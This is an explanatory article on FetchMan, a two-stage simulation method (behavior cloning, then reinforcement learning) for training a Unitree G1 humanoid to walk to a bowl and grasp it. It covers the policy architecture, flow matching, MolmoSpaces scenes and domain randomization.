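# FetchMan: training a humanoid robot in simulation to walk to an object and grasp it

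## What FetchMan is and what problem it addresses

FetchMan is a method for training a humanoid robot, entirely in simulation, to walk up to an object and pick it up. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington developed it and posted their paper as a preprint in August 2026. The US defense research agency DARPA and Cisco Research provided part of the funding. The researchers used the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. In 30 real-world trials, in scenes not used in training, the G1 walked to a bowl and picked it up 22 times (73.3%).

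On 6 September 2026, the French site Techno-Science ran a short article on FetchMan, *Ce robot a appris dans 150 000 mondes virtuels*. In it, Adrien (2026) wrote that the success rate still leaves a lot of room for improvement before such a robot could work reliably in ordinary places, where objects, obstacles and people move around all the time. That seems fair. The result is interesting mainly because the robot had never practiced the task in the physical world.

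### The task

Roboticists call a task loco-manipulation if the robot must both move around and handle an object. Walking and grasping are each hard for a humanoid, and combining them adds another difficulty because where the robot stops determines what its arm can reach. If it stops half a step short, even a good grasping motion will miss the object.

In FetchMan's task, the robot starts some distance from a bowl that is already in view of its head camera. It must walk to the bowl, reach for it, close its hand on it and lift it. The trial succeeds when the robot lifts the bowl and fails if time runs out first, with no partial credit for arriving at the right spot or touching the rim. The robot isn't given a map or the bowl's coordinates, so it has to locate the bowl using its head and wrist cameras.

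Despite its name, FetchMan does not search for the bowl or carry it anywhere after grasping it, and it does not open doors or drawers to reach objects. The main policy handles only bowls, though the researchers trained a second, less successful one that takes the name of an object as text. The task is also short, and the simulated examples the robot learned from average about 16 seconds each.

The researchers also ran an easier test in which the robot only has to grasp and lift the bowl. It starts at a standoff, a position near the bowl from which it can begin to reach. They report success on this test as "manipulation" and success on the full task as "loco-manipulation". Comparing the two helps to separate grasping failures from failures of the approach. A robot that grasps well from the standoff but does badly on the full task is probably walking to the wrong place or starting to reach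 at the wrong moment.

### Basic terms

A policy is the trained neural network that turns what the robot senses into commands. If the bowl appears small and on the left in the head camera's image, a good policy outputs a command to walk forward and turn left. When the wrist camera shows the rim between the robot's fingers, it outputs a command to close the hand. The robot's computer runs the policy repeatedly during a trial, each time on new images. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs accomplish the task, so no programmer writes rules such as "if the bowl is on the left, turn left".

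One way to train a policy is to give it demonstrations, which are recorded performances of the task. Each recording pairs what the robot sensed at a given moment, called an observation, with the command that went with it. In many robotics projects, a person produces the demonstrations by steering the robot. For FetchMan, a hand-written program called the scripted controller produces them in the simulator. It walks a simulated G1 up to a bowl, lowers the hand, closes it and lifts, while the simulator records the camera images and commands.

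Behavior cloning trains the policy to reproduce the commands in demonstrations. For example, at one moment in a recording, the hand hovers over the bowl and the recorded command moves it down one centimeter. The network receives the images from that moment and produces its own command. If that command would move the hand down two centimeters, the training program adjusts the network so that its next command will be closer to one centimeter. The program repeats this many times across all the moments in the recordings.

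Behavior cloning measures how closely a policy's commands match the recorded ones. The training program never checks whether the robot has lifted a bowl off the table, so a policy can match the recordings very closely and still fail to grasp the bowl because it misses by a few centimeters.

Reinforcement learning tests the policy by having it try the task, and training makes rewarded behavior more likely. FetchMan's reward is 1 if the robot picks up the target and 0 if it does not. For example, the robot might make two attempts to pick up a bowl from the same starting position. In the first, it reaches too early and misses. In the second, it takes one more step before reaching and gets the bowl. Training then makes the policy more likely to act as it did in the second attempt, even if no demonstration contains that exact sequence of movements.

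The robot first learns by copying demonstrations because a network with random initial settings would practically never lift a bowl. Every attempt would score 0, so the training program would have no better attempts to favor over worse ones. Copying gives the robot a policy that succeeds some of the time, which reinforcement learning can then improve.

The scripted controller acts on privileged information, meaning facts that the simulator holds and the policy never receives. The controller reads the bowl's exact position from the simulator and keeps track of which step of the task it has reached, while the policy has to work from images. If a box hides half of the bowl, the controller still has the position of the bowl's center to the millimeter, but the policy must infer it from the visible half of the rim. The researchers could not simply install the controller on the real robot and skip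 the learning, because an unfamiliar room has no simulator from which to read the coordinates. The mismatch between what the controller uses and what the policy receives is central to the researchers' explanation of why copying eventually stopped improving the robot.

Zero-shot transfer means running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot with no training on real data. For FetchMan, the researchers chose the version of the network that did best on a fixed set of 100 simulated starting positions, loaded it onto the physical G1, and tested it on a real bowl without first collecting real grasps to help it adjust. This is a demanding test because any difference between the simulator and the world, in how things look or move, first appears when the robot is already running.

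### Why simulation suited walking first

Zero-shot transfer has become common practice for walking. Figure, a company that builds humanoids, describes the procedure in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It simulated thousands of copies of its robot in parallel, each with slightly different physical properties, and trained a single network to control them all on varied terrain, with changes in motor response and with trips, slips and shoves. Figure says that a few hours of computing produced years' worth of simulated walking, and that the resulting policy ran on the real robots without additional tuning.

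This works mainly because the simulated robots vary. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, but for a network that can keep thousands of slightly different simulated robots upright, the real one is in effect one more variant, because its weight and joint friction fall somewhere in the same range. Engineers call this training method domain randomization. Figure was advertising a product, so its claims about how well the robot walks deserve some caution, but the general approach is well established for legged machines.

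Walking is well suited to training in simulation for two reasons. First, the contact that a simulator has to model accurately is mostly between feet and a floor, which is about as simple as contact gets, and a robot whose foot slides a little can often correct itself on the next step. Second, a basic walking policy can work with just joint angles and measurements of the body's tilt and rotation. These are short lists of numbers that a simulator can produce without rendering images.

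Handling objects has neither advantage. When fingers close on a bowl, the outcome depends on friction, the exact shape of the rim, and forces at several small contact patches that appear and disappear within a fraction of a second. A modest error in the simulated friction can determine whether the robot grips the bowl firmly or drops it. The robot also has to find the bowl with its cameras, so the simulator must generate images close enough to real ones that the policy can handle both.

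For a long time, researchers also had few varied simulated rooms to train robots in. Floors are much alike, but furnished rooms differ in layout, lighting, surfaces and clutter, so a policy trained in only a few of them may not work in others. Each new room requires 3D models of furniture and objects, arranged sensibly.

By 2025, reinforcement learning in simulation had mostly succeeded in simpler setups, according to *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (Lin, Sachdev and colleagues, 2025). Some of those setups used a single hand. Others were "state-based", which means that the policy received quantities such as the object's position as numbers and did not have to work them out from images. Lin and colleagues trained a humanoid in simulation to use vision to grasp an object and move it to a goal, lift a box, and pass an object from one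 hand to the other. FetchMan is one of several later projects that add walking.

### Why real demonstrations are costly for a humanoid

Instead of using a simulator, researchers can collect demonstrations on the real robot. They usually do this by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task, often with a headset and hand controllers, while a computer records the sensor readings and commands.

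Collecting demonstrations with an arm on a fixed base is slow but manageable. The arm cannot fall over, the operator controls only one arm and one gripper, and someone can set up the next attempt by putting the object back on the table. Even so, it is hard to collect enough demonstrations for tabletop tasks because current learning methods need so many.

Nearly every part of teleoperation is harder with a humanoid. The operator has to direct the walking as well as the hands, and the robot has to keep its balance throughout. A fall can damage an expensive machine or hurt a bystander. Yu, Zheng and colleagues concede in *OASIS* that teleoperation gives the best recordings available, but it requires dedicated physical space, and resetting the scene between attempts takes time. With a walking robot, a reset presumably means returning both the robot and the object to their starting places.

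Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlocking In-the-Wild Loco-Manipulation with Robot-Free Egocentric Demonstration* that hardware and safety limits also keep teleoperation inside the laboratory. This may be the more serious problem, because it affects what the data contain as well as how much they cost. A thousand recordings from one laboratory show the same floor under the same lights, so a policy trained on them may not work well in somebody's kitchen. Each recording is also harder to get with a humanoid than with a robot arm, yet Shi and colleagues describe humanoid loco-manipulation as needing more data.

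All of these researchers were proposing substitutes for teleoperation, so they had a reason to emphasize its drawbacks, but a rough calculation supports their criticism. FetchMan's simulated demonstrations, one for each of about 150,000 scenes, add up to roughly 650 hours of robot time. An operator working forty hours a week would need about four months to record that much, even if the robot never fell, missed a grasp or needed a reset. The operator would also need to record in 150,000 different places.

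Simulation also requires somebody to build the scenes and write the controller that performs the task in them, and the policy may still fail on real hardware. But most of that work is done once, at the start. After that, another thousand demonstrations take only some computer time, and a simulated robot that falls over does no damage.

FetchMan trains a policy in two stages, both in simulation. In the first stage, the policy learns to imitate the scripted controller's demonstrations by behavior cloning. Adding demonstrations improved the robot's performance at first, but eventually made no measurable difference. In the second stage, the policy attempts the task many times, and reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely. The researchers then ran the resulting policy on the real G1.

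## What the robot sees and what the policy commands

The policy has the same inputs and outputs in both training stages and on the real robot. It takes in two camera images and 14 measurements of the robot's own body, and outputs commands of 15 numbers each. The robot carries out ten commands per second.

### Inputs

One camera is in the head and has a fisheye lens, which gives a very wide view but distorts the picture toward the edges. The other is on the wrist. Each supplies a color image 224 pixels high and 384 pixels wide. The measurements listed in *FetchMan* (Rayyan, Li and colleagues, 2026) are the height of the robot's base (roughly, its pelvis), the base's sideways tilt (roll) and forward tilt (pitch), the angles of three waist joints and seven right-arm joints, and how far the gripper is open.

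The policy receives no leg-joint angles, no speeds, and no information about the left arm. It also has no memory, so it computes its commands from only the current images and measurements. An observation from mid-stride can therefore look much like one from just after the robot has stopped. Rayyan and colleagues left out a history of past frames because including it would have required more computing resources at every training step, but the omission makes it harder for the policy to copy a demonstrator that keeps track of its own progress.

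### The 15-number command

| Part of the command | Numbers | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Base velocity (forward, sideways, turning) | 3 | Leg controller |
| Base height | 1 | Leg controller |
| Waist joint angles | 3 | Joint motors, directly |
| Right-arm joint angles | 7 | Joint motors, directly |
| Gripper opening | 1 | Gripper motor, directly |

The G1 has 29 motorized joints: twelve in the legs, three in the waist and seven in each arm. A policy could set the torque, or turning force, at each joint, but FetchMan's policy outputs 15 commands instead. Rayyan and colleagues credit this change with making both behavior cloning and reinforcement learning feasible at their scale.

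The drop from 29 numbers to 15 probably saves less than the drop in how often they change. Commands change ten times a second and torques 200 times, so a 16-second demonstration contains 2,400 numbers as commands and 92,800 as torques. The commands are also much easier to relate to the images. A network can learn from pictures when to walk forward. But the right torque for the left knee depends on which foot is carrying the weight and how the body is tipping, and the cameras show little of either.

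Using a working leg controller also helps reinforcement learning, because the robot usually stays on its feet even when the policy is poor, and many attempts at least get near the bowl. A poor policy that set torques would mostly make the robot fall.

### From commands to torques

The policy issues new commands at 10 Hz (ten times a second). The leg controller, a separate neural network trained beforehand, runs at 50 Hz and controls the legs so that the base follows the commanded velocity and height. The simulator computes torques and the resulting motion at 200 Hz. For each command, the leg controller runs five times and the simulator advances 20 steps.

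For the waist and the right arm there is no network between command and motor. A simple rule called proportional-derivative (PD) control converts each target angle into a torque:

$$u = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here $u$ is the torque, $q^{*}$ the target angle, $q$ the joint's current angle and $\dot{q}$ its turning speed. The constants $k_p$ and $k_d$ are positive and fixed in advance. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward its target, and the second like a damper that keeps it from swinging past.

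Rayyan and colleagues identify the leg controller as SONIC, a humanoid controller from the chip company NVIDIA. They say it has two networks, one for balancing on the spot and one for walking, and switches between them at a fixed threshold on the commanded velocity. But Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SONIC*, describe a single network that controls all 29 joints. The descriptions probably differ because NVIDIA distributes two different controllers together. NVIDIA's *GR00T-WholeBodyControl Documentation* lists SONIC separately from an older family called Decoupled WBC (for "whole-body control").

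The older one fits FetchMan's description much better. Strands Labs' *WBC (Whole-Body-Control)*, a guide to software that runs these controllers on the G1, describes a balancing network and a walking network that run at 50 Hz and take a velocity and a height as input. The walking network takes over when the size of the velocity command exceeds 0.05. In NVIDIA's *Decoupled WBC* guide, the keyboard controls move the base forward and back, move it sideways, turn it, and raise or lower it, which are the same four base commands FetchMan uses. However, the controller in the Strands Labs guide also moves the waist, which FetchMan's policy commands itself, so Rayyan and colleagues presumably overrode the controller's waist commands.

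If FetchMan used the older controller, the published account of SONIC's training may not apply to that controller. Luo and colleagues trained SONIC itself with a method called motion tracking. They started with about 700 hours of motion-capture recordings of people walking, dancing, gesturing and handling things. They converted these movements to the G1's proportions and dropped those the robot could not perform, such as climbing stairs, which left 611 hours, or more than 100 million frames. In simulation, the network received a short stretch of a recorded movement as input, and reinforcement learning trained it to make the robot reproduce that movement. The reward was higher when the robot's body parts matched the recording more closely in position and speed, and lower when its motion was jerky or unstable. SONIC's training gives this reward at every frame, whereas FetchMan's gives its reward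 once per attempt.

Luo and colleagues also used domain randomization, including occasional shoves. The largest version, with 42 million adjustable numbers, took seven days to train on 128 graphics processors. In simulation, it reproduced 99.6% of the test movements, all of kinds absent from the training data, and a real G1 completed 123 of 124 movements.

FetchMan's training leaves the leg controller unchanged, and the same controller runs in the simulator and on the robot. Its response to a command can still differ between the two because the real feet, motors and floor differ from the simulated ones. Rayyan and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that this response is a fixed property of the system and does not add to the differences between simulation and reality. When Luo and colleagues compared the same 124 movements in simulation and on the real G1, the average position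 error of the upper body hardly changed (21.8 mm against 22.2 mm), while that of the feet rose from 29.0 mm to 53.7 mm. FetchMan can probably tolerate errors of this kind while walking, since the effect of a short step is visible in the next image.

### From images to tokens

The policy's network has three parts: an image encoder, a small network for the body measurements, and a transformer that generates the commands.

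The encoder is DINOv3 in its mid-sized ViT-B/16 version. It divides each 224 by 384 image into a 14 by 24 grid of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels. For each of the 336 squares, it outputs a token, a list of numbers describing that part of the image in relation to its surroundings. FetchMan's two cameras together yield 672 tokens. Each token has 768 numbers, according to *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), a study that used the encoder to find doctored areas in photographs.

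DINOv3 learned from images without human labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested its tokens on tasks such as estimating depth, outlining objects and matching points on three-dimensional objects across images. A robot needs similar geometric information to reach for a rim. Rayyan and colleagues believe that this information carries over from rendered images to real ones, and their robot performed much worse when they replaced DINOv3 with another encoder.

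FetchMan also keeps the DINOv3 encoder frozen and trains only the other two parts of the network. Freezing the encoder saves computation and prevents it from specializing in the look of simulated images, which could hurt a policy that has to work with real cameras.

However, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* that freezing the encoder lowered success on a simulated tabletop benchmark by 19.8 percentage points. Their small policy used DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They trained and tested in the same kind of simulated scenes, so the encoder could specialize in those scenes without hurting its test results. It is hard to say whether freezing helps or hurts FetchMan overall. Chen and colleagues' policy also did better with each image compressed to 48 tokens (97.0%) than with the full grid of tokens (83.2%), which is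 what FetchMan's transformer receives.

A small network converts the 14 body measurements into a state token, which joins the 672 image tokens. The transformer then processes a set of tokens that represent future commands. In an operation called cross-attention, each command token takes in a weighted mix of information from the 673 observation tokens, and the weights depend on the contents of both the command token and the observation tokens. Training can lead to high weights between a token for an arm movement and the image squares that show the bowl's rim.

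### Generating commands by flow matching

Having the network predict a command directly is the simplest method, but it works badly when demonstrations disagree. FetchMan's scripted controller chooses at random among the grasps within reach, so two nearly identical images of a bowl may come with different arm movements, one toward the left side of the rim and one toward the right. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict the average of the two, which puts the hand over the bowl's hollow middle.

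Flow matching avoids this by starting from random numbers and moving them in small steps toward a plausible set of commands. Rayyan and colleagues do not print their training objective, but the standard one, which Chen and colleagues use in essentially the same form, works as follows. Let $A$ be a demonstrated sequence of commands. In FetchMan it has 16 commands of 15 numbers each, so $A$ holds 240 numbers. Let $\epsilon$ be 240 random numbers drawn from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\tau$ be a number between 0 and 1. The training program mixes the two:

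$$A^{\tau} = (1-\tau)\,\epsilon + \tau A$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstration. As $\tau$ grows, the mixture moves along a straight line whose direction, the derivative of $A^{\tau}$ with respect to $\tau$, is $A - \epsilon$. The network learns to predict this direction by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\left\| v_{\theta}(A^{\tau}, \tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \right\|^{2}\,\right]$$

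Here $\theta$ is the network's adjustable numbers, $o$ is the observation paired with the demonstrated commands, and $v_{\theta}$ is the direction the network predicts. The double bars with the exponent 2 mean the sum of the squared differences over all 240 numbers. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over demonstrated moments, random draws of $\epsilon$ and values of $\tau$.

When the robot is running there is no demonstration to mix in. The program draws fresh noise $A^{0}$ and follows the predicted directions in $N$ equal steps, each of length $\Delta\tau = 1/N$:

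$$A^{\tau+\Delta\tau} = A^{\tau} + \Delta\tau\; v_{\theta}(A^{\tau}, \tau, o)$$

After the last step, $A^{1}$ is the sequence of commands. Rayyan and colleagues do not give their value of $N$. Chen and colleagues use 10, as does *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), an influential robot policy. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only four and computes the image tokens once for all four steps. For reinforcement learning, *FetchMan* adds some noise at each step.

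A simplified example shows why this does not end in the average. Suppose the whole sequence were a single number, and for a given image half the demonstrations had +1 (left side of the rim) and half had −1 (right side). A perfectly trained network starts from a random draw of 0.50 and takes four steps. At the start, the noise is unrelated to the side, so the best prediction points toward the average of 0, and the number moves to 0.375. The second step takes it to 0.305. By now a positive value is more likely to have come from a left-side demonstration, and the predicted direction turns upward. The third step gives 0.425 and the fourth gives 1.00. A starting draw of −0.50 would have ended at −1.00, so the random draw determines which side of the rim the hand goes to.

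### Action chunks and delta targets

An action chunk is a short sequence of future commands that the policy predicts at once. FetchMan's policy predicts 16 commands, which cover 1.6 seconds. The robot carries out the first eight and discards the rest, and the policy then predicts a new chunk from new images. This happens every 0.8 seconds, or about 20 times in a 16-second attempt.

Chunks keep successive commands consistent. If the policy drew new noise for every command, it might aim for the left side of the rim at one moment and the right side a tenth of a second later. Chunks also let the network run less often, but they make the robot react late. If somebody moves the bowl just after the robot looks, the arm keeps heading for the old position for most of a second. The delay doesn't affect balance in the same way, because the leg controller still responds to the body's tilt 50 times a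 second. Chen and colleagues carry out all 12 or all 50 predicted commands before looking again, depending on the benchmark. In one set of ScaleVLA's tests, Yu and colleagues predict 16 commands and carry out 8, as FetchMan does.

For 11 of the 15 numbers (base height, the three waist joints and the seven arm joints), the network does not predict the target itself. Following Black and colleagues, it predicts a delta target, the difference between the target and the value measured when the chunk began. If $x_t$ is the measured value at time $t$ and $\delta_k$ is the network's output for the $k$th command in the chunk, the robot receives the target

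$$x^{*}_{k} = x_t + \delta_k$$

Each of the 16 commands is given as a difference from the same starting value $x_t$ rather than from the previous command, so an error in one does not affect the others.

Deltas are mostly small numbers around zero, whatever position the arm is in, and the network can hold the arm still by predicting zero. If it predicted absolute angles, it would have to reproduce the arm's present position accurately to hold it still, and a small error would make the arm jump at the start of a chunk. Rayyan and colleagues found that the real robot almost never succeeded without deltas. The gripper opening and the three velocities remain absolute. There is little choice for the velocities, because the observation contains no measured speed to use as a starting value.

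### One cycle of 0.8 seconds

All the numbers describing the robot's state and commands in this example are invented. The robot is walking toward a table and has about 20 cm to go before its arm can reach the bowl. The measurements include a base height of 0.74 m, a shoulder angle of 0.30 radians (about 17 degrees) and a fully open gripper. DINOv3 converts the two images into tokens, and the transformer turns 240 random numbers into 16 commands. Four of them might look like this:

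| Command | Time | Forward speed | Base height: delta, target | Shoulder: delta, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 s | 0.40 m/s | 0.00, 0.74 m | 0.00, 0.30 rad |
| 4 | 0.3 s | 0.30 m/s | −0.01, 0.73 m | +0.02, 0.32 rad |
| 8 | 0.7 s | 0.00 m/s | −0.02, 0.72 m | +0.16, 0.46 rad |
| 16 (discarded) | 1.5 s | 0.00 m/s | −0.04, 0.70 m | +0.60, 0.90 rad |

The robot carries out eight forward speed commands: 0.40, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00 m/s. Each lasts a tenth of a second, so the total commanded distance is 20 cm. During this time the leg controller runs 40 times, and in simulation the torques change 160 times. At the eighth command the velocity is zero, which is below the threshold, so the leg controller switches from its walking network to its balancing network. By then the arm has begun to rise and the body has begun to sink a little.

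The robot will probably not have covered the full 20 cm. Strands Labs reports a simulated run in which the G1 moved at about 0.38 m/s when the command was 0.5 m/s. If the robot fell short by the same proportion here, it would have walked about 15 cm and stopped 5 cm too early. The discarded commands would have sent the hand toward the bowl from that spot. Instead, the policy receives new images in which the bowl is still slightly too far away. A good policy then takes another small step instead of reaching right away.

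### What the fixed leg controller rules out

The policy can command only a velocity and a height from the legs. Rayyan and colleagues note that the robot therefore cannot brace itself against a heavy object or widen its stance to reach farther. It also cannot recover from disturbances beyond those the leg controller already handles, because FetchMan's training never adapts that controller. These limits don't matter much for a light bowl on a table at a suitable height, but they would for a full crate or an object at the back of a deep shelf.

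Rayyan and colleagues see the alternative as a return to 29 torques, with the policy learning to balance and grasp at the same time, which they lacked the resources to do. A middle course may be to keep a fixed controller but give it a more detailed command. Luo and colleagues did this with the whole-body controller SONIC, whose command had 64 numbers encoding a movement of the entire body, plus 14 for the hands. Their G1 walked to a trash can and stood on one leg to press the pedal with its other foot in seven of ten trials. FetchMan's command has no number for where a foot should go. The format of the longer command also mattered, as success on the same task fell to 20% when the policy predicted body poses directly. The result also depended on 200 teleoperated demonstrations, while FetchMan uses none.

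## How the simulated scenes and demonstrations were made

Rayyan and colleagues wrote a program to produce FetchMan's demonstrations. It loads a furnished virtual house, places a simulated G1 some distance from a bowl and runs the scripted controller. The houses come from MolmoSpaces, an open library that several of the FetchMan researchers helped create.

### The MolmoSpaces library

*MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of over 230,000 indoor scenes and 130,000 object models that works with three common robot simulators. A robot can handle about 48,000 of the objects, and the collection includes 42 million grasps for them, or roughly 870 per object. Each grasp is a position and orientation from which a gripper can hold the object.

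RoboCasa, an earlier simulation framework for household robots, had 120 scenes. Kim and colleagues took most of their scenes from larger existing collections, which researchers had used mainly to study navigation. Some of that work relied on "magic grasps", which skip the physics of contact.

FetchMan uses three of the library's five scene sets. For ProcTHOR-10k, a program laid out houses of one to ten rooms by fixed rules and furnished them with models from AI2-THOR, an older household simulator. ProcTHOR-Objaverse follows the same approach but adds objects from Objaverse, a large public collection of 3D models. The layout rules did not cover most of these objects, so Kim and colleagues matched each type to the most similar AI2-THOR type and had the program place it by the rules for that type.

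The Holodeck set includes more than homes. A large language model furnished each scene from a text prompt that named one of 101 types of place, such as a classroom or a museum. Nine in ten prompts also included a style drawn from descriptions of imaginary people. One prompt was for the favorite waiting room of a vinyl record collector. A search program then positioned the furniture to satisfy the layout constraints, and could arrange items such as school desks in a grid.

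| Scene set | Scenes | Objects a robot can pick up, per scene | Stability test | Overlap test | Lift test | Opening test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR-10k | 12,000 | 34 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| ProcTHOR-Objaverse | 110,000 | 47 | 98.4% | 99.1% | 98.7% | 93.7% |
| Holodeck | 110,000 | 61 | 94.9% | 93.7% | 99.6% | 65.2% |

Kim and colleagues use different names for these sets. *Assets and resource manager*, a documentation page from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), matches their names to the ones used here. The page lists about 120,000 scenes for ProcTHOR-10k, but the correct figure is probably 12,000, because the library's total of about 232,000 doesn't add up otherwise.

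The last four columns give pass rates in physical tests. Many of the scenes and objects were not designed for realistic physics, and a slight overlap between a cup and a shelf, for example, may cause problems only once a simulator computes forces. Kim and colleagues first simulated each scene for about 20 seconds to let it settle. They then removed objects that kept jittering, loose objects that overlapped fixed ones, and the smaller of any two loose objects that overlapped. In the lift test, they pushed each loose object upward and checked whether it rose at least 5 cm. In the opening test, they checked whether doors, drawers and similar parts could move through at least 70% of their range. Holodeck's low score on the opening test matters little for FetchMan, because its robot doesn't open anything.

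A scene can pass all four tests and still be a poor guide to real grasping. Kim and colleagues also ran existing policies, trained mainly on real-world data, on simulated picking tasks and compared the results with 752 real picking trials. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96. That is encouraging, but it comes from only a few policies, all controlling an arm on a fixed base. It also shows only that policies that did better in simulation tended to do better in reality, and the success rates could still differ a lot between the two.

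Kim and colleagues' program found grasps by looking for pairs of points on opposite sides of an object where two fingers could squeeze it. It kept up to 1,000 varied grasps per object and discarded those in which the object slipped when the gripper moved or twisted. In early tests inside furnished scenes, many grasps still failed, partly because the program had generated them without gravity or surrounding objects. Kim and colleagues then favored grasps that touched the object near the center of the fingertips.

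The grasps had been filtered and slip-tested for the Robotiq 2F-85, a different two-finger gripper from the G1's Dex1-1. Rayyan and colleagues therefore filtered them again, keeping those that suited the Dex1-1's shape and that the G1's arm could reach. They do not report repeating the slip test with the Dex1-1.

### One episode from start to finish

An episode is one simulated attempt at the task. The program that sets up each episode closely follows the one in *MolmoB0T* (2026), an Allen Institute for AI project that trained a tabletop arm and a wheeled robot on simulated demonstrations. For example, the program might select a house with a bowl on the kitchen table.

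The program first maps the free floor. It divides the floor into cells and enlarges every fixed obstacle by the radius of the robot's footprint. It can then treat the robot as a single point that can stand in any cell outside the enlarged obstacles.

Next it looks for a starting position in a ring around the bowl. If $p$ is a candidate position on the floor and $p_m$ is the bowl's position, the candidate must satisfy

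$$r_{\min} \le \lVert p - p_m \rVert \le r_{\max}$$

The double bars mean distance, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the ring's inner and outer radii. Rayyan and colleagues do not give values for either radius. The program turns the robot toward the bowl, then rotates it by a random angle of up to 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to either side, so the bowl is not always straight ahead.

The program then puts the full simulated robot at each candidate position in turn and accepts the first one where the robot touches nothing and its head camera can see the bowl. The contact check is in 3D because checking on a flat map would rule out usable positions near furniture. The G1 starts with its arms held forward, and on a flat map a hand above the tabletop overlaps the table even though it touches nothing. The 3D check allows a much smaller $r_{\min}$, so the demonstrations include starts in tight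 spaces close to the bowl.

The scripted controller now plans a route to the standoff with A\*, a standard path-finding method. A\* explores the map cell by cell, always continuing from the cell $n$ with the lowest value of

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g(n)$ is the length of the route from the start to that cell and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left, such as the straight line to the goal. If one cell is 2 m along a route with 3 m left, and another is 3 m along with 1.5 m left, A\* continues from the second, because 4.5 is less than 5. As long as the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it finds is also the shortest. For this step the controller enlarges the obstacles further, which keeps the route some distance from the furniture.

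The controller reduces the route to a few straight segments and sends velocity commands that move the robot along them. It keeps the robot's body facing the bowl, so the robot may have to sidestep around a chair. This presumably helps keep the bowl in the head camera's view, which matters for training a policy that has no memory.

At the standoff, the robot needs a grasp. The library stores each grasp relative to the object, so the controller first converts it to a position and orientation in the room:

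$$T_g = T_m\,G$$

Here $G$ is the stored grasp, $T_m$ is the bowl's position and orientation, and $T_g$ is where the hand has to go. The controller then uses inverse kinematics, which works backward from a desired hand position to the joint angles that produce it. It looks for arm angles $q$ and a base height $z$ such that

$$F(q, z) \approx T_g$$

where $F$ gives the hand's position and orientation for any choice of $q$ and $z$. The solution must also keep the robot's parts from colliding with each other.

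Letting the robot's body height vary makes more grasps possible. If the bowl is on a low table, the arm may be unable to reach the rim at the right angle while the robot stands upright, but able to once the robot lowers its body by 10 cm. The controller picks one of the reachable grasps at random and keeps it for the whole episode. The demonstrator in *MolmoB0T* instead ranks the feasible grasps by factors such as distance from the hand and from the object's center of mass, and takes the highest-ranked one. Random choice gives FetchMan's data more variety, but makes hand placement less consistent across demonstrations.

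The rest of the episode has four phases. In "reach", the arm brings the hand near the bowl, and in "descend", it lowers the hand to where it will grasp the bowl. In "close", the gripper shuts, and in "lift", the arm raises the bowl. The controller moves to the next phase when the hand reaches the current phase's target. It stores the current phase as a number, which the policy never receives.

Rayyan and colleagues discard an episode if the controller finds no valid path or no feasible grasp, or if a phase takes too long. They do not mention a separate check that the bowl left the table. If there is none, the controller could complete every phase without lifting the bowl, and the recording would stay in the dataset. They also do not report how many episodes they discarded.

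*FetchMan* does not describe any retries either. In *MolmoB0T*, the demonstrator starts again from the first phase if it misses or drops the object, and training gives extra weight to these second attempts. FetchMan's demonstrations apparently contain no such examples, so the robot would learn little from copying them about what to do after a missed grasp.

### Full episodes and grasp-only episodes

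Rayyan and colleagues generate 80% of their episodes in full, with both walking and grasping, as just described. In the other 20%, the robot starts at the standoff and goes through only the four grasping phases. At that split, 150,000 demonstrations would include about 120,000 full episodes and 30,000 grasp-only ones.

One purpose of the grasp-only episodes is to balance the data. Walking can take up much of a full episode, while the grasp is short and can fail because of a one-centimeter error. Grasp-only episodes add more examples of grasping without repeating the walk.

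The grasp-only episodes also vary the robot's starting posture. In every full episode, the robot arrives at the standoff with its arms forward and its gripper open, because the scripted controller never moves them on the way. A policy trained only on full episodes would have no examples of reaching from any other posture. But a learned policy makes small errors, and by the time the robot reaches the table, its elbow may have drifted or its gripper may be half closed. In the grasp-only episodes, the program therefore varies the arm's starting angles around their usual values and sets the gripper anywhere from fully open to fully closed. The policy can then learn, for example, to open a closed gripper before it lowers the hand.

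### Domain randomization

Rayyan and colleagues also vary the conditions of every episode, including how the room looks and where the bowl is.

The program changes the surface textures of walls, floors, counters, tables and doors. Without this, the policy might learn to find the bowl by its contrast with one wood grain and then fail on a white table. The program also varies the position, color and strength of each light and switches its shadows on or off. Otherwise the policy could mistake a dark shadow for part of the bowl, or fail to detect the bowl in a dim room. The program also slightly varies the white of the robot's body, since its arm is often in the picture and looks different under different lamps.

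The program varies the cameras to guard against small differences between the simulated and real robot. It shifts and turns both cameras slightly, and changes their field of view and how strongly the head camera's fisheye lens bends the image. If the real head camera pointed 4 degrees away from its simulated direction, a bowl one meter away would appear about 7 cm from its true position. A policy trained with one exact camera position could miss by that much. Rayyan and colleagues do not give the ranges they used. *MolmoB0T* shifted its wheeled robot's head camera by up to 1 cm and turned it by up to 4 degrees in each direction.

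The program also varies the height of the table or counter within the G1's reach. A policy trained at only one height could learn to lower the hand by a fixed amount, so the hand would hit a higher table or stop above a bowl on a lower one. When the program changes the height, it traces which objects rest on which and moves them all up or down together. It also shifts the bowl slightly so that its position relative to the table edge varies.

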